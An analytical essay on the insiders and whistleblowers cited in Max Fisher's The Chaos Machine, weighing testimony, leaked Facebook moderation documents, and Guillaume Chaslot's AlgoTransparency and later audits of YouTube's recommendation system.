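# Insiders and whistleblowers in Max Fisher's The Chaos Machine

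## The book's insiders and the kind of evidence each gave

*The Chaos Machine* is a 2022 book about social media by Max Fisher, an American journalist then at The New York Times. He had reported for years on wars and upheavals abroad, and had contributed to a Times series on social media that was a finalist for a Pulitzer Prize in 2019. Taub and Fisher's article *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match* (2018) opens with a family in rural Sri Lanka whose relative had died after a beating. The authorities blamed a traffic dispute, but rumors spread on Facebook that the attackers were part of a Muslim plot against the country's Buddhist majority.

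Fisher argues that the social media companies, which make their money by holding attention, built software to find whatever holds it longest. In one country after another, he says, this turned out to be material that provokes outrage, feeds conspiracy theories or sets groups against each other, and the platforms then pushed it to people who had not looked for it. He links this process to events ranging from the harassment of women in the video-game industry to the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. In a review of the book titled *Are You Outraged Yet?*, Miller points out that Fisher accuses the companies of exploiting and worsening existing hatreds, not of creating hatred where there was none. Fisher's remedy is to switch off the recommendation software.

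Fisher makes three claims that need separate proof: the systems favored such material, this harmed people, and the companies knew.

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and orders what a user sees next, such as the posts in a Facebook feed or the videos that YouTube lists beside the one now playing. On the large platforms it works mainly by predicting engagement, which means measurable activity such as time spent, clicks, comments, shares and reactions. In *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms*, a guide for American judges, Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues (2026) compare it to a grocery store whose shelves rearrange themselves around each shopper. Someone who lingers by the candy finds more candy further on, while a shopper who prefers tortilla chips sees different shelves. The people running the store don't have to favor candy for this to happen. The software records what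 each shopper did, estimates what that shopper will reach for next, moves it closer, and uses the reaction to correct the next estimate.

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explains why companies rank posts by engagement. A company may want revenue or contented users, but a program can't use either goal to decide which post to put first at a given moment. It can use clicks, which register immediately. Angry material rises only if people engage with it more than with other material, so Narayanan attributes such effects to users and algorithms together. Fisher's thesis therefore needs evidence about both how people behaved and what the software did in response.

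### Testimony, measurement and documents

Much of that evidence comes from individuals. In his prologue, which Science Friday published as *How Big Tech's Obsession With Engagement Destabilized Society*, Fisher describes a scattered effort to find out what the technology does to people, and says the book is "told in part through the people who led it." He writes that most of them started out as technology enthusiasts and that some worked in Silicon Valley. The epilogue is titled "Whistleblowing." In a favorable journal review, also titled *The Chaos Machine*, Glor (2025) identifies four types of evidence in the book: scholarly research, interviews, insider information and logic. The material from insiders and early critics is itself mixed.

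Some of the evidence is testimony, an insider's account of what he or she saw and heard at work. Testimony is often the only way to learn what colleagues intended or feared. But it depends on the witness's memory and position in the company, and one worker seldom sees a whole platform. Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, gave only testimony.

Researchers outside a company can repeatedly record what its platform displays, and others can repeat their measurements, but outsiders can't see the code or the company's reasons. Renée DiResta, an outside critic, worked this way where she could. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, gave testimony about his time at the company and later measured its recommendations from outside.

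Leaked documents preserve what staff wrote at the time, usually without expecting the public to read it. Their value depends on which files the leaker could access, but not on the leaker's memory. Frances Haugen and a content moderator whom Fisher calls Jacob both provided this kind of evidence. The Wall Street Journal first reported on Haugen's cache of internal Facebook documents in September 2021, as Hendrix (2022) recounts in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*. Jacob also gave testimony about a different matter from the one in his files.

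### What Parker admitted and what DiResta could see

Parker spoke at a public event in Philadelphia in November 2017, and Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook* printed his remarks. He said the people who built the first social media applications asked themselves how to take up as much of a user's time and attention as possible. Likes and comments gave users a small reward, which led them to post more and so get more likes and comments. He called this a "social-validation feedback loop" that exploited a weakness in human psychology. He said that he, Facebook's co-founder Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram's Kevin Systrom "understood this consciously" and went ahead anyway. Lee's *Facebook founding president sounds alarm* reports that Facebook did not respond when the BBC asked for a reaction.

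Parker was in a position to know, but he admitted knowing only about a design meant to form a habit. He said nothing about algorithms that favor divisive posts or about violence. In the same remarks, he doubted whether he had understood, in the early days, the consequences of bringing everyone onto the network, and he called the effects of a network with a billion or more users unintended.

DiResta came to the subject as a parent. In 2015 she was helping supporters of a California bill to end opt-outs from school vaccination, and she noticed that polls in the districts ran at around 85 percent in favor while Twitter posts under the bill's hashtag were almost all hostile. In FRONTLINE's *Renee DiResta*, an interview from May 2018, she describes mapping the conversation with a data scientist, Gilad Lotan. They found, for example, that 0.6 percent of the participants sent a quarter of the tweets.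 Their measurements are evidence that a small, well-organized group was gaming the platform, not that an algorithm was promoting extreme material unprompted.

Her evidence on the algorithm itself was thinner. Facebook recommended material to her about Pizzagate, a false story about a child-abuse ring run by leading Democrats, before she had heard of it. She attributes this to collaborative filtering, a standard technique in which software recommends to one person what similar people have liked. If enough people who join groups about chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying) also join groups about Pizzagate, the software will recommend Pizzagate to the next chemtrails enthusiast, who never searched for it. The mechanism is well understood, but she could not tell how often it operated. She could see an anti-vaccine group grow on Facebook but not whether its new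 members came through a recommendation or a search, which the company's data would have shown. She calls her evidence from Facebook "very anecdotal."

DiResta never met with Facebook officially. Employees who had read her articles wrote to say that they were seeing the same things and did not know what to do, and she passed examples to friends inside the company. She remembers being told in 2015 and 2016 that the company would look into the matter internally, and that people have a right to free speech. So some staff had noticed a problem by then. When the interviewer asked whether the company lacked curiosity about it, she said she did not know what the internal conversations had been like.

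### Jacob and the moderation rulebooks

Jacob worked for an outsourcing firm that reviewed posts for Facebook and Instagram. He had loved the internet since childhood and admired Zuckerberg, and at first he felt that the job gave him a part in history. His team went through thousands of posts a day from around the world and flagged the ones that broke a rule.

Fisher writes that over some months in 2017 and 2018, the team noticed the posts becoming more hateful, conspiratorial and extreme. They "sensed" that the more inflammatory a post was, the more widely the platforms spread it, and the pattern seemed to hold across dozens of countries and languages at once. They also complained about the rulebooks, which ran to hundreds of confusing and often contradictory pages. Some of the most important, on terrorist recruitment and tense elections, contained factual errors and obvious loopholes.

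Jacob wrote up the team's findings and concerns and sent them to his superiors. His immediate bosses were sympathetic, he said, but months went by and he never heard back from headquarters. In early 2018 he contacted Fisher, whose articles on social media and mass violence seemed to confirm what he was seeing, and he eventually gave him more than 1,400 pages of internal rules and training material. He believed that distance and bureaucracy had kept the warnings from Zuckerberg, and that Zuckerberg would want to fix things once he heard. His story is evidence that a contractor's staff raised an alarm, but it doesn't establish whether anyone in charge at Facebook received it.

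When Facebook learned what Fisher had, it invited him to its headquarters in late 2018 to talk with about a dozen policy officials. He found them candid and well prepared on terrorists, state hackers and the wording of incitement rules. The conversation changed when he asked about dangers created by the platform itself. The head of global policy told him that the types of abuse weren't new but the power of amplification was. The head of cybersecurity said that society was only beginning to understand the consequences. Fisher concluded that his question was taboo there. People whose job was to write removal rules may also have known little about research on ranking. However, Fisher later learned that company researchers had warned in a 2018 presentation that the algorithms were feeding users divisive content.

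His report on the files, *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, appeared in The New York Times in December 2018. He described dozens of PowerPoint presentations and Excel spreadsheets with no master document, including some 200 pages on hate speech. The Balkans file listed the Bosnian war criminal Ratko Mladic as a fugitive, although police had arrested him in 2011. A slide on India misstated the country's blasphemy law. Guidelines for Pakistan warned moderators against starting a "PR fire." Moderators told the newspaper they faced pressure to review about a thousand items a day, at eight to ten seconds a post. One described a rule to approve anything nobody in the office could read. Facebook confirmed the documents were authentic and said it had since updated some of them.

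All of this concerns how Facebook decided what to take down. So does the newspaper's own summary, *5 Takeaways From Facebook’s Leaked Moderation Documents*, which covers who wrote the rules, what was wrong with them, how contractors applied them and what part the company's business interests played. One sentence in the main report says that an algorithm tends to promote the most provocative content, but Fisher does not attribute this to the files or to any person. He also does not mention in the report the trend that Jacob's team had noticed. He describes his source there as an "employee" who feared that Facebook had too much power and too little oversight, and had made too many errors. In the book, four years later, he describes the same man as a contractor alarmed by rising extremism. The two descriptions are compatible, and Fisher may have kept the first one vague to protect him, but only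 the second is relevant to recommendation algorithms.

The book's evidence from Jacob that inflammatory posts traveled further is the impression of one team of moderators. The team may well have been right, and their work gave them reason to suspect it, but they had no way to check. Moderators mostly see posts that users have reported or software has flagged, so a queue can grow more hateful because the platform has, because people report more, or because detection improves. Monika Bickert, the head of global policy, told The New York Times that Facebook's technical systems were identifying "more and more potential violations." Showing that inflammatory posts reach more people also requires comparing them with ordinary posts, few of which moderators ever see.

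Facebook's reply (2018) came the day after the report, covered the same subject and did not mention ranking. It objected first to the word "secret," because it had long published its Community Standards and had added its internal enforcement guidelines earlier that year. Lapowsky and Levy (2018), in *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post*, had reported in April that the company was releasing almost the whole playbook, in 27 pages. The leaked documents were about fifty times longer and included country briefings and a spreadsheet of banned groups and people, so "secret" was too strong for the general rules but fair enough for much of the rest.

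Facebook also denied that reviewers had quotas, which is hard to reconcile with what moderators told the newspaper. Both accounts could be true if the outsourcing firms set their own targets, which is conceivable given how little Facebook could see of their operations.

The sharpest dispute was over Myanmar. Fisher had reported that the guidelines told moderators to leave up posts supporting Ma Ba Tha, an extremist Buddhist group, and that Facebook corrected this only after the newspaper asked about it. Facebook answered that it had banned the group in April 2018, six months before the newspaper's first inquiry, but conceded that "one outdated training deck" had remained in circulation. Both accounts can be true, because a ban existed but some moderators had instructions that contradicted it. Activists in Myanmar said that posts praising the group were still widespread months after the ban.

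### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers mostly admired the reporting. Shaw, in *The science of the Nudge*, a review for The New York Times, called the book "authoritative and devastating," and Publishers Weekly's *The Chaos Machine* praised it for bringing so much material together. Miller found the general argument familiar from earlier books but thought none had traced the path from attention to recommendation to radicalization so clearly. He preferred the chapters where Fisher reports from the scene. Kirkus Reviews' *The Chaos Machine* was also favorable, but it criticized Fisher's liberal outlook as sometimes too evident and noted that he says little about groups on the left.

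Harvey (2022), in *The Inside Story of How Social Media Rewired Our Minds*, made the same complaint more angrily, and added that Fisher picks convenient examples and mistakes correlation for cause. Harvey could have chosen better examples. One is German research in which hostility to refugees among Facebook users fell when internet access failed, a comparison that comes closer than most to isolating a cause. Another is an experiment in which economists had randomly chosen users deactivate their accounts, and random selection is the usual way to rule out the other factors Harvey has in mind. The criticism applies more strongly to Jacob's team, who had no comparison.

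A reviewer excerpted on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, makes the more basic objection that the Khmer Rouge carried out a genocide without Facebook and that lynch mobs are far older than Twitter. Fisher claims only that the platforms made existing hatreds worse, so this does not refute him. But finding hateful posts before a massacre is not enough to show that they made it worse, because one would also have to know what would have happened without them. That is hard to know in Myanmar. Miller notes that hostility to the Rohingya there goes back to the early twentieth century and says it flared up when media restrictions were lifted. But the country was also emerging from direct military rule in those years, so the timing alone cannot separate Facebook's effect from that of the other changes.

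## Guillaume Chaslot's account of YouTube and how AlgoTransparency worked

Guillaume Chaslot, a French programmer, had worked on a recommendation algorithm himself, unlike Jacob's team, and he later found a way to count what it recommended. He wrote his doctorate on the board game Go, which computers played badly at the time. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, says he began working on YouTube's recommendations in 2010. MIT Technology Review says he worked at YouTube in 2011 and then at Google, its owner, until 2013.

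Chaslot told KQED that YouTube was full of videos claiming that the earth is flat or that vaccines cause illness, and that the algorithms he was working on promoted them. He expected the company to welcome a solution. He told his manager he wanted to get people out of "filter bubbles," in which software keeps showing a person the same kind of material. The manager said it wasn't a good idea. Chaslot carried on anyway, and Google fired him in October 2013. Google cited his job performance, according to Zeynep Tufekci's New York Times opinion article *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018). Chaslot believes he was fired for pushing too hard for changes. Neither Google nor YouTube addressed his version when MIT Technology Review asked. Both explanations may describe the same events, since a manager could easily treat time spent on an unwanted project as poor performance.

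His proposals aimed for variety. In one 2011 prototype for Google search, someone who searched for "Ford Focus" would first see results about that car, then results about cars in general, and further down something from earlier searches, such as ice skating. The prototype did not check whether pages were true.

In a news report quoted in Using Data's *But there are so many of them*, Chaslot says he discovered how severe the problem was in 2014, after he had left, when he sat on a long bus ride in France next to a man watching one video after another claiming that the government planned to kill a quarter of the population. So although, by his account, at least one manager had heard by 2013 that the recommendations were too narrow, it is less clear how strongly Chaslot had warned anyone about conspiracy theories. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* adds that he could not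 get his colleagues even to recognize the problem, which, if that is right, means they had heard a warning and did not believe it.

### Why watch time might favor conspiracy theories

Chaslot's argument starts from the goal YouTube gave its software. The company sells advertising, and the longer people watch, the more ads it can show them. In CJR's *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018), he said that staff were supposed to focus on time spent on the site above everything else, including the quality of information.

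An April 2019 Bloomberg News investigation by Mark Bergen confirms this part of Chaslot's account. The Daily Herald also ran it, as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. Bergen reports that in 2012 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and rewrote its recommendation software to reach it. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later said the goal had given the technical staff "a North Star." YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. Bergen's confirmation is useful because, by MIT Technology Review's dates, Chaslot may have moved to another part of Google before the change.

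A program with this goal compares videos by the total time people are likely to spend watching them. Suppose it can offer one of two videos to 100 people. Fifty would watch all of a six-minute science clip, for a total of 300 minutes. Only ten would start a film about a secret plot, but they would watch for 40 minutes each, for a total of 400. The program chooses the film, although 90 of the 100 people don't want it. If it can identify those ten, it will get even more viewing by showing them the film and everyone else the clip. Chaslot described this result to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, saying that a small part of the public sees disinformation over and over while nobody else notices (*Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

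He also argues that conspiracy videos in particular hold people for so long because someone who comes to believe that newspapers, scientists and governments are lying has fewer other places to go for information, and so spends more time on YouTube. "For the algorithm it's a super-cool win," he told KQED. The software then recommends such videos more, their makers earn more from advertising, and other people see that they can make money from similar videos, whether or not they believe the claims. Chaslot complained in Media Matters' *How YouTube facilitates right-wing radicalization* that the company assumed maximizing watch time would give neutral results.

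A program that counts clicks rewards misleading titles. Watch time has the advantage of penalizing them, because viewers leave when they find out what the video is. Chaslot accepts that engagement can be good for people, and gives listening to music as an example.

The doubtful step in Chaslot's argument is his claim that conspiracy videos hold viewers longer. He supports it with reasoning and with Mark Zuckerberg's remark that content close to the limits of Facebook's rules is more engaging. TNW's *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) reports that a Google spokesperson disagreed at a conference that year, saying the company's own studies found that people engage more with quality content. Both could be right, because good videos may do better on average while conspiracy videos do better with a minority. A system that chooses separately for each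 viewer would then recommend conspiracy videos to that minority.

YouTube usually answers that Chaslot is describing an old system. A spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review that the software had "changed substantially" in the five years since he left, and that besides watch time it now took into account how satisfied people were, using surveys, likes and dislikes. This is a fair objection to using his memories as evidence about 2018, but it doesn't contradict his account of the earlier goal.

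### Other warnings inside YouTube

Chaslot's knowledge of the company ends in 2013. In 2016, Google engineers published a paper on a new recommendation system built on a neural network, software that learns patterns from large amounts of data. Bergen reports that YouTube had been using the system since 2015. Chaslot therefore can't say from experience how it behaved during the 2016 election, or what managers knew about it by then.

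In 2017 Chaslot told YouTube staff that he had seen their software promote terrorist videos, and he says they acted on it. EU DisinfoLab reports that he also raised flat-earth videos with them and that they did nothing. He told the parliamentary committee that when he asked people in the companies about harms in general, he was surprised at how little they knew. He said they told him explicitly that they responded to public pressure and did not look for problems themselves. This is evidence that YouTube failed to investigate harms, which is a different accusation from Fisher's claim that the companies knew about them.

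Bergen's investigation has better evidence of what people at YouTube knew. He spoke to more than twenty people who worked there or had recently left, most of whom he does not name. Some engineers called the success of troubling videos that broke no rule "bad virality." Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google who spoke on the record, had suggested before leaving in 2016 that YouTube keep such videos on the site but stop recommending them. The head of YouTube policy turned the proposal down. In January 2019 YouTube adopted much the same idea for "borderline content," videos that come close to breaking its rules.

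Some warnings reached the top of the company. Three days after the 2016 election, at a staff meeting Wojcicki had called, an employee worried aloud that outlets known for provocation, such as Breitbart News and Infowars, dominated the most-watched election videos. According to someone who was there, staff discussed the concern widely, but no immediate change of policy followed. In October 2017 Wojcicki proposed paying video makers according to engagement. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan, partly because he worried it would make filter bubbles worse, according to two people familiar with the exchange. Another person attributed the decision to the plan's complexity. If the first two are right, Google's leadership understood the risk by then and in this case acted on it.

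In early 2018, an employee tried to show how much YouTube depended on such material. The employee grouped videos from the "alt-right," a loose far-right movement, into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. Someone familiar with the executive team did not recall the executives seeing the experiment. A former executive told Bergen that company lawyers had advised staff outside moderation, always verbally, not to search for questionable videos, because knowing about them could weaken YouTube's legal position.

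YouTube disputed that Wojcicki was inattentive and that the company put engagement first. It said it had spent the previous two years working on its content problems, and that since 2017 its recommendations had used a measure called "responsibility," which included viewer surveys. It declined to describe the measure fully. On the most-watched election videos, a spokeswoman declined to comment on the meeting but said extreme content generally did not perform well.

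Almost all of these episodes date from 2016 or later. A former senior manager told Bergen that before then staff had been so absorbed in their goals that "I don't know if we really picked up our heads." Together, the accounts make a good case that senior people at YouTube were hearing about the problem from late 2016. The evidence for the years when Chaslot worked there comes mostly from him.

### How the program counts recommendations

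In 2016 Chaslot started recording YouTube's recommendations from outside the company, and the work grew into a project called AlgoTransparency. Its program starts from a seed, which in the early versions was a search term. It searches YouTube for the term and opens the top results. Beside each video is the "up next" list, whose first video plays automatically if autoplay is on. The program records the list, follows a sample of the videos on it, records the lists beside those, and repeats this for several rounds. It then counts how often each video appeared. For trying this by hand, AlgoTransparency suggests searching for a politician's name and then clicking the first recommended video six times in a row.

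Suppose a search opens videos A and B, and the program records two recommendations beside each video.

| Video opened | Its up next list |
|---|---|
| A | C, D |
| B | C, E |
| C | E, F |
| E | C, F |

Across the four lists, C appears three times, E and F twice each, and D once, so the program reports C as the most recommended video. A and B score zero because they appear in none of the lists, even though they were the top search results.

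The score does not depend on how many people watch the videos. The list beside A counts as much as the list beside B, even if B has a thousand times the audience. So C's score of three doesn't measure how many people saw a recommendation for C or how many clicked on it.

The program also uses an account with no viewing history. YouTube personalizes some of its recommendations, so a blank account shows what the software recommends to a new viewer, without the influence of Chaslot's own viewing. Most viewers have a history, however, and Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, explains in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022) that programs of this kind reveal the algorithm's default settings rather than what people see from day to day.

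Chaslot published the code, so others could repeat the work with different settings. But he chose the search terms for the public website, and the results were uneven. Tubefilter (2018) found that a search for "vaccines facts" led most often to a video that fed anti-vaccine conspiracy theories. A search for "global warming" led to an episode of Caillou, a cartoon for small children, which shows that a program that keeps clicking can end up off the subject.

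Later the project replaced search terms with a fixed list of more than 800 channels and looked for videos recommended from many of them. In 2019, after the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, the analysis of the report recommended from the most channels came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. This ranking depended on counting channels, since other videos about the report had more recommendations in total and the RT video had relatively few views. Chaslot said nobody really understood why it had happened. Google told TNW that it could not reproduce this result or most of AlgoTransparency's others, and that the method did not accurately reflect how recommendations work.

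Chaslot replied that Google could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends. He gave MIT Technology Review the example of a video with 2.5 million views about the Parkland school shooting. Those views might have come from 50 million YouTube recommendations, or from 500,000 recommendations followed by people sharing the video themselves. The public can't tell which, although Chaslot told the parliamentary committee that YouTube already gives channel owners such figures for their own videos.

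### The 2016 election study

A few weeks after Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, Chaslot published a first analysis. He wrote that more than 80 percent of the recommended videos favored Trump, whether the program had started from "Trump" or "Clinton."

The Guardian then checked his data and published its findings in February 2018. Reporters took the 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended most often, from a database of 8,052, and judged which candidate, if any, each one helped. They classed 643 as partisan, of which 551 (86 percent) favored Trump and 92 favored Hillary Clinton.

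The 86 percent figure excludes the 357 videos that the reporters did not class as partisan. Of all 1,000 videos, 55 percent favored Trump and 9 percent favored Clinton. All three percentages count each video equally, regardless of how often YouTube recommended it.

A larger problem is the study's lack of a baseline. If 86 percent of all the partisan election videos on YouTube favored Trump, an algorithm that picked among them at random would produce the same result. If only half did, the algorithm leaned heavily toward him. The study also doesn't measure what people chose to watch without recommendations, which would be another useful comparison.

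YouTube told the Guardian that it strongly disagreed with the method, the data and the conclusions. It said its systems reflect what people search for, how many videos are available and what people choose to watch, so the result showed viewers' interests and not a bias toward a candidate. This explanation is reasonable, but YouTube did not publish the figures that would support it. The explanation is also closer to Chaslot's position than it looks, because he does not think YouTube set out to help Trump, and the videos that held viewers longest in 2016 may have been attacks on Clinton.

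Chaslot himself cautions that his sample is not representative of everything YouTube recommended. It came from two search terms and a blank account.

These objections don't undermine the finding that YouTube recommended dozens of videos making wild claims about Clinton to an account that had never watched anything. Some claimed, for instance, that she had Parkinson's disease or had been involved in murders. This is direct evidence of what the system did and needs no baseline, but it can't show that the system preferred such videos or that they changed anyone's vote.

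### The figures for single topics

Fisher also repeats Chaslot's figures for global warming and Pope Francis. They come from a 2017 post by Chaslot. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, summarized the post in *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017). Of the most recommended videos on global warming, 70 percent called it a hoax, against 25 percent of Google search results. Conspiracy theories about Pope Francis were also far more common among the recommendations than in search results. On the question of whether the earth is flat or round, 90 percent of the recommended videos supported a flat earth.

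The percentages are based on small samples. Chaslot compared the first twenty results in each list, so 70 percent means 14 videos, 90 percent means 18, and the 25 percent from Google means five web pages. Reclassifying one result changes the figure by five percentage points.

Chaslot's results are also easy to misread. He had a list of the twenty videos that turned up most often after his program started from one search and followed many links. Someone who watched a single climate lecture might have seen none of them in the recommendations beside it. Responsible Intelligent Systems misreads the results when it says that if you watch a video on climate change, 70 percent of the recommendations that follow will call climate change a hoax.

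These small comparisons are better than the election study in one respect, because Chaslot also looked at the results of YouTube's own search for the same words, which draws on the same stock of videos. If conspiracy theories are much more common among the recommendations than in those results, the supply of videos can't be the whole explanation. The flat-earth figure is still the weakest of the three, because hardly anyone makes a video to argue that the earth is round. Even software that didn't favor conspiracy theories might recommend mostly flat-earth videos to someone who searches for the topic.

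## Whether later studies bear out Chaslot's claims about YouTube

Chaslot claimed that YouTube recommended many conspiracy theories and extreme videos, and that people therefore watched more of them than they otherwise would have. The two claims need different tests, and his own counts measured only what YouTube recommended. Researchers have since counted recommendations on a much larger scale, and a few have found ways to test whether recommendations change what people watch. Most of this research started after YouTube had begun to change its software.

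### What YouTube changed in 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false accounts of the attacks of September 11, 2001. It expected the change to affect less than one percent of its videos, starting with a very small set in the United States. The videos would stay up, people could still find them by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

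To decide which videos to demote, YouTube had people rate some videos and used the ratings to train software to assess the rest. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, explains that up to nine people rated each video and that doctors advised on medical treatments.

YouTube has given two figures for the effect. Its *our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reported that views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent in the United States. By December the company reported a 70 percent drop in watch time from recommendations, counting only channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Both figures leave out people who found the videos some other way, so someone who stopped seeing a flat-earth film in the up next list and searched for it instead would count as part of the reduction.

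YouTube also said that this material made up a fraction of one percent of what Americans watched on the site, less than meditation videos, though on a site that size this is still a lot of viewing.

### How many conspiracy videos YouTube recommended

Chaslot helped to check the company's claims in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). The researchers recorded more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, beginning in October 2018. They started with 250 of the most popular English-language channels, followed recommendations until they had 12,000, and kept a group devoted to news and information. About 1,080 of these channels remained at the end of the study. Every day a program with no viewing history opened the latest video from each channel and recorded the first 20 recommendations beside it. The researchers then analyzed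 the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most often that day.

Nobody could watch so many videos, so the researchers trained a program, called a classifier, to identify conspiratorial ones, using about 1,100 examples. It analyzed each video's title, description, tags, transcript and comments, with viewers' comments counting for almost two-thirds of the result. The researchers then tested it on 340 new videos. Of the videos it flagged, 78 percent were conspiratorial, and it caught 86 percent of all the conspiratorial videos in the test.

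They allowed for false alarms by weighting each flagged video by the probability that it was conspiratorial, so a video with a probability of 0.7 counted as 0.7 of a video. They did not adjust for conspiracy videos the program missed, so the true share may have been higher than they reported.

The conspiratorial share of recommendations peaked at almost 10 percent at the end of 2018, shortly before YouTube's announcement. It fell steadily from April 2019 to 3 percent around the start of June, then partly recovered. This count gives every starting video the same weight, as AlgoTransparency's scores did. The researchers also made a second count that gave more weight to recommendations beside more widely viewed videos. On this measure the peak was about 6 percent, and by the end of the study the share was only 40 percent below its level when YouTube announced the change.

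A fall from 10 percent to 3 is a cut of 70 percent, which is in line with YouTube's figures, but the low point was brief and the measures were different. The researchers measured a share of recommendations, while YouTube measured views and watch time. The researchers also counted a broader category of videos. They found few recommendations for videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or September 11, the examples in YouTube's announcement, but many for videos about ancient aliens, religious prophecies and QAnon, a conspiracy theory built on anonymous posts by someone who claimed access to government secrets. YouTube's figures could be accurate for the videos it had decided to demote even if it went on recommending plenty of others.

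The pattern among channels supports this. Ten channels that accounted for more than 20 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 fell to less than half a percent. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than half a percent to 25 percent. Faddoul and colleagues say that most of the five mixed legitimate videos with conspiratorial ones. They conclude that YouTube could technically demote almost any topic it chose, and note that they found no recommended conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus.

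Chaslot was a co-author, so the study is not an independent check on his earlier work. But its method is much stronger, and the researchers published their training examples and list of channels. The study is good evidence that in late 2018 YouTube often recommended conspiracy theories to new viewers who started from ordinary news.

### Why 10 percent and 70 percent can both be right

Chaslot's searches on single topics had produced much higher figures, such as 70 percent for global warming. The main difference is that he started from searches on disputed subjects, while the later study started from news channels and counted recommendations on every subject.

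Suppose a day's news videos lead to 1,000 recommendations. Ten are about the shape of the earth, and nine of those are flat-earth videos. Flat-earth videos are then 90 percent of the recommendations on that topic and 0.9 percent of the total. The 0.9 percent figure is a better guide to what a typical news viewer would see, while the 90 percent figure better reflects what happens to someone who becomes curious about the topic.

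Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, tested how much an audit's starting point affects its results. Their program first watched 32 videos, either fringe or mainstream, to build a watch history. It then opened either an obscure fringe video or a popular mainstream one and followed the recommendations to a depth of ten. The video it opened influenced the results significantly more than the history did. Two careful audits of the same software can therefore disagree because they started from different videos. However, a study by Alfano and colleagues, cited in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, found that YouTube tended to promote conspiracy theories even after fairly innocuous searches.

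Fisher's book also uses maps of YouTube channels by the researchers Jonas Kaiser and Adrian Rauchfleisch. The maps link two channels when YouTube recommends one alongside the other, so channels that the software treats as similar form clusters. A map can show that an extreme channel is one click away from a moderate one, but not how many people clicked. Outsiders now have more trouble collecting such data. *Forgetful by Design?* (Rieder, Padilla and Coromina, 2025) reports that in 2023 YouTube withdrew the "related videos" feed that researchers had used to study its recommendations.

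### Audits of the later system

Zeynep Tufekci claimed in a 2018 article that YouTube keeps offering viewers more extreme versions of whatever they are watching, which is more than Chaslot's figures could support. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with 100,000 automated accounts that had politically slanted viewing histories. Videos were scored from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). As the accounts followed recommendations, the average score moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for left-wing accounts. The accounts got strongly partisan videos from the start, and these became only slightly more extreme.

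Two audits from 2026 found other reasons for concern about what YouTube recommends. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) studied the national news section of YouTube in France during the 2022 presidential campaign. In more than 12,000 sessions, a program opened a random news video in a browser with no history, let autoplay choose four more, and recorded the recommendations. Of the recommendations that went to politicians the researchers had placed on a left-right scale, about 99 percent went to those from far-left and far-right parties. The paper's totals differ between analyses, but this proportion holds in each.

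Like Chaslot's 2016 election study, this one lacks a baseline, so it can't rule out that the far-left candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon and his allies posted far more videos than the centrists. Politicians from far-left or far-right parties can also post ordinary campaign videos.

*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) found signs that what people read on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations. Automated browsers visited news articles that fact-checkers had labeled as misinformation, then returned to YouTube. The recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims in Chrome, which by default allowed Google to track these visits, but not in Brave, which blocks such tracking. The result is preliminary, and the shift was tiny, 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A video debunking a false claim would probably also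 score as similar to it.

### Whether recommendations changed what people watched

All of these audits measure what YouTube offers. A program with no viewing history can't show what people would have watched without recommendations, because its designers, rather than a viewer's tastes, determine what it clicks on. Even a program with a realistic history can't show this without something to compare it with, since someone who likes conspiracy theories may find just as many through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites.

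Records of real viewing have the opposite gap. They list what people clicked on but not what else YouTube offered them.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They had records of what a large panel of Americans watched on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. From these they took the histories of 125 users, of whom 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right news. For each user, the experiment had four steps:

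1. Four bots (automated accounts) watch the same 60 videos that the user watched, in the same order, so that YouTube has the same information about all of them.
2. One bot goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the user really watched.
3. The other three follow recommendations only. One always takes the first video in the up next list, another picks from that list at random, and the third picks at random from the homepage.
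4. The researchers score each video by the political slant of its channel and compare the bot that copied the user with the bots that followed recommendations.

On a scale where zero is neutral and higher numbers are further to the right, suppose the copying bot's videos average 0.20 and those of a bot following recommendations average 0.12. The researchers would attribute the difference of 0.08 to the user's own preferences. If the recommendations had been pushing the user to the right, the bot following them would have the higher average.

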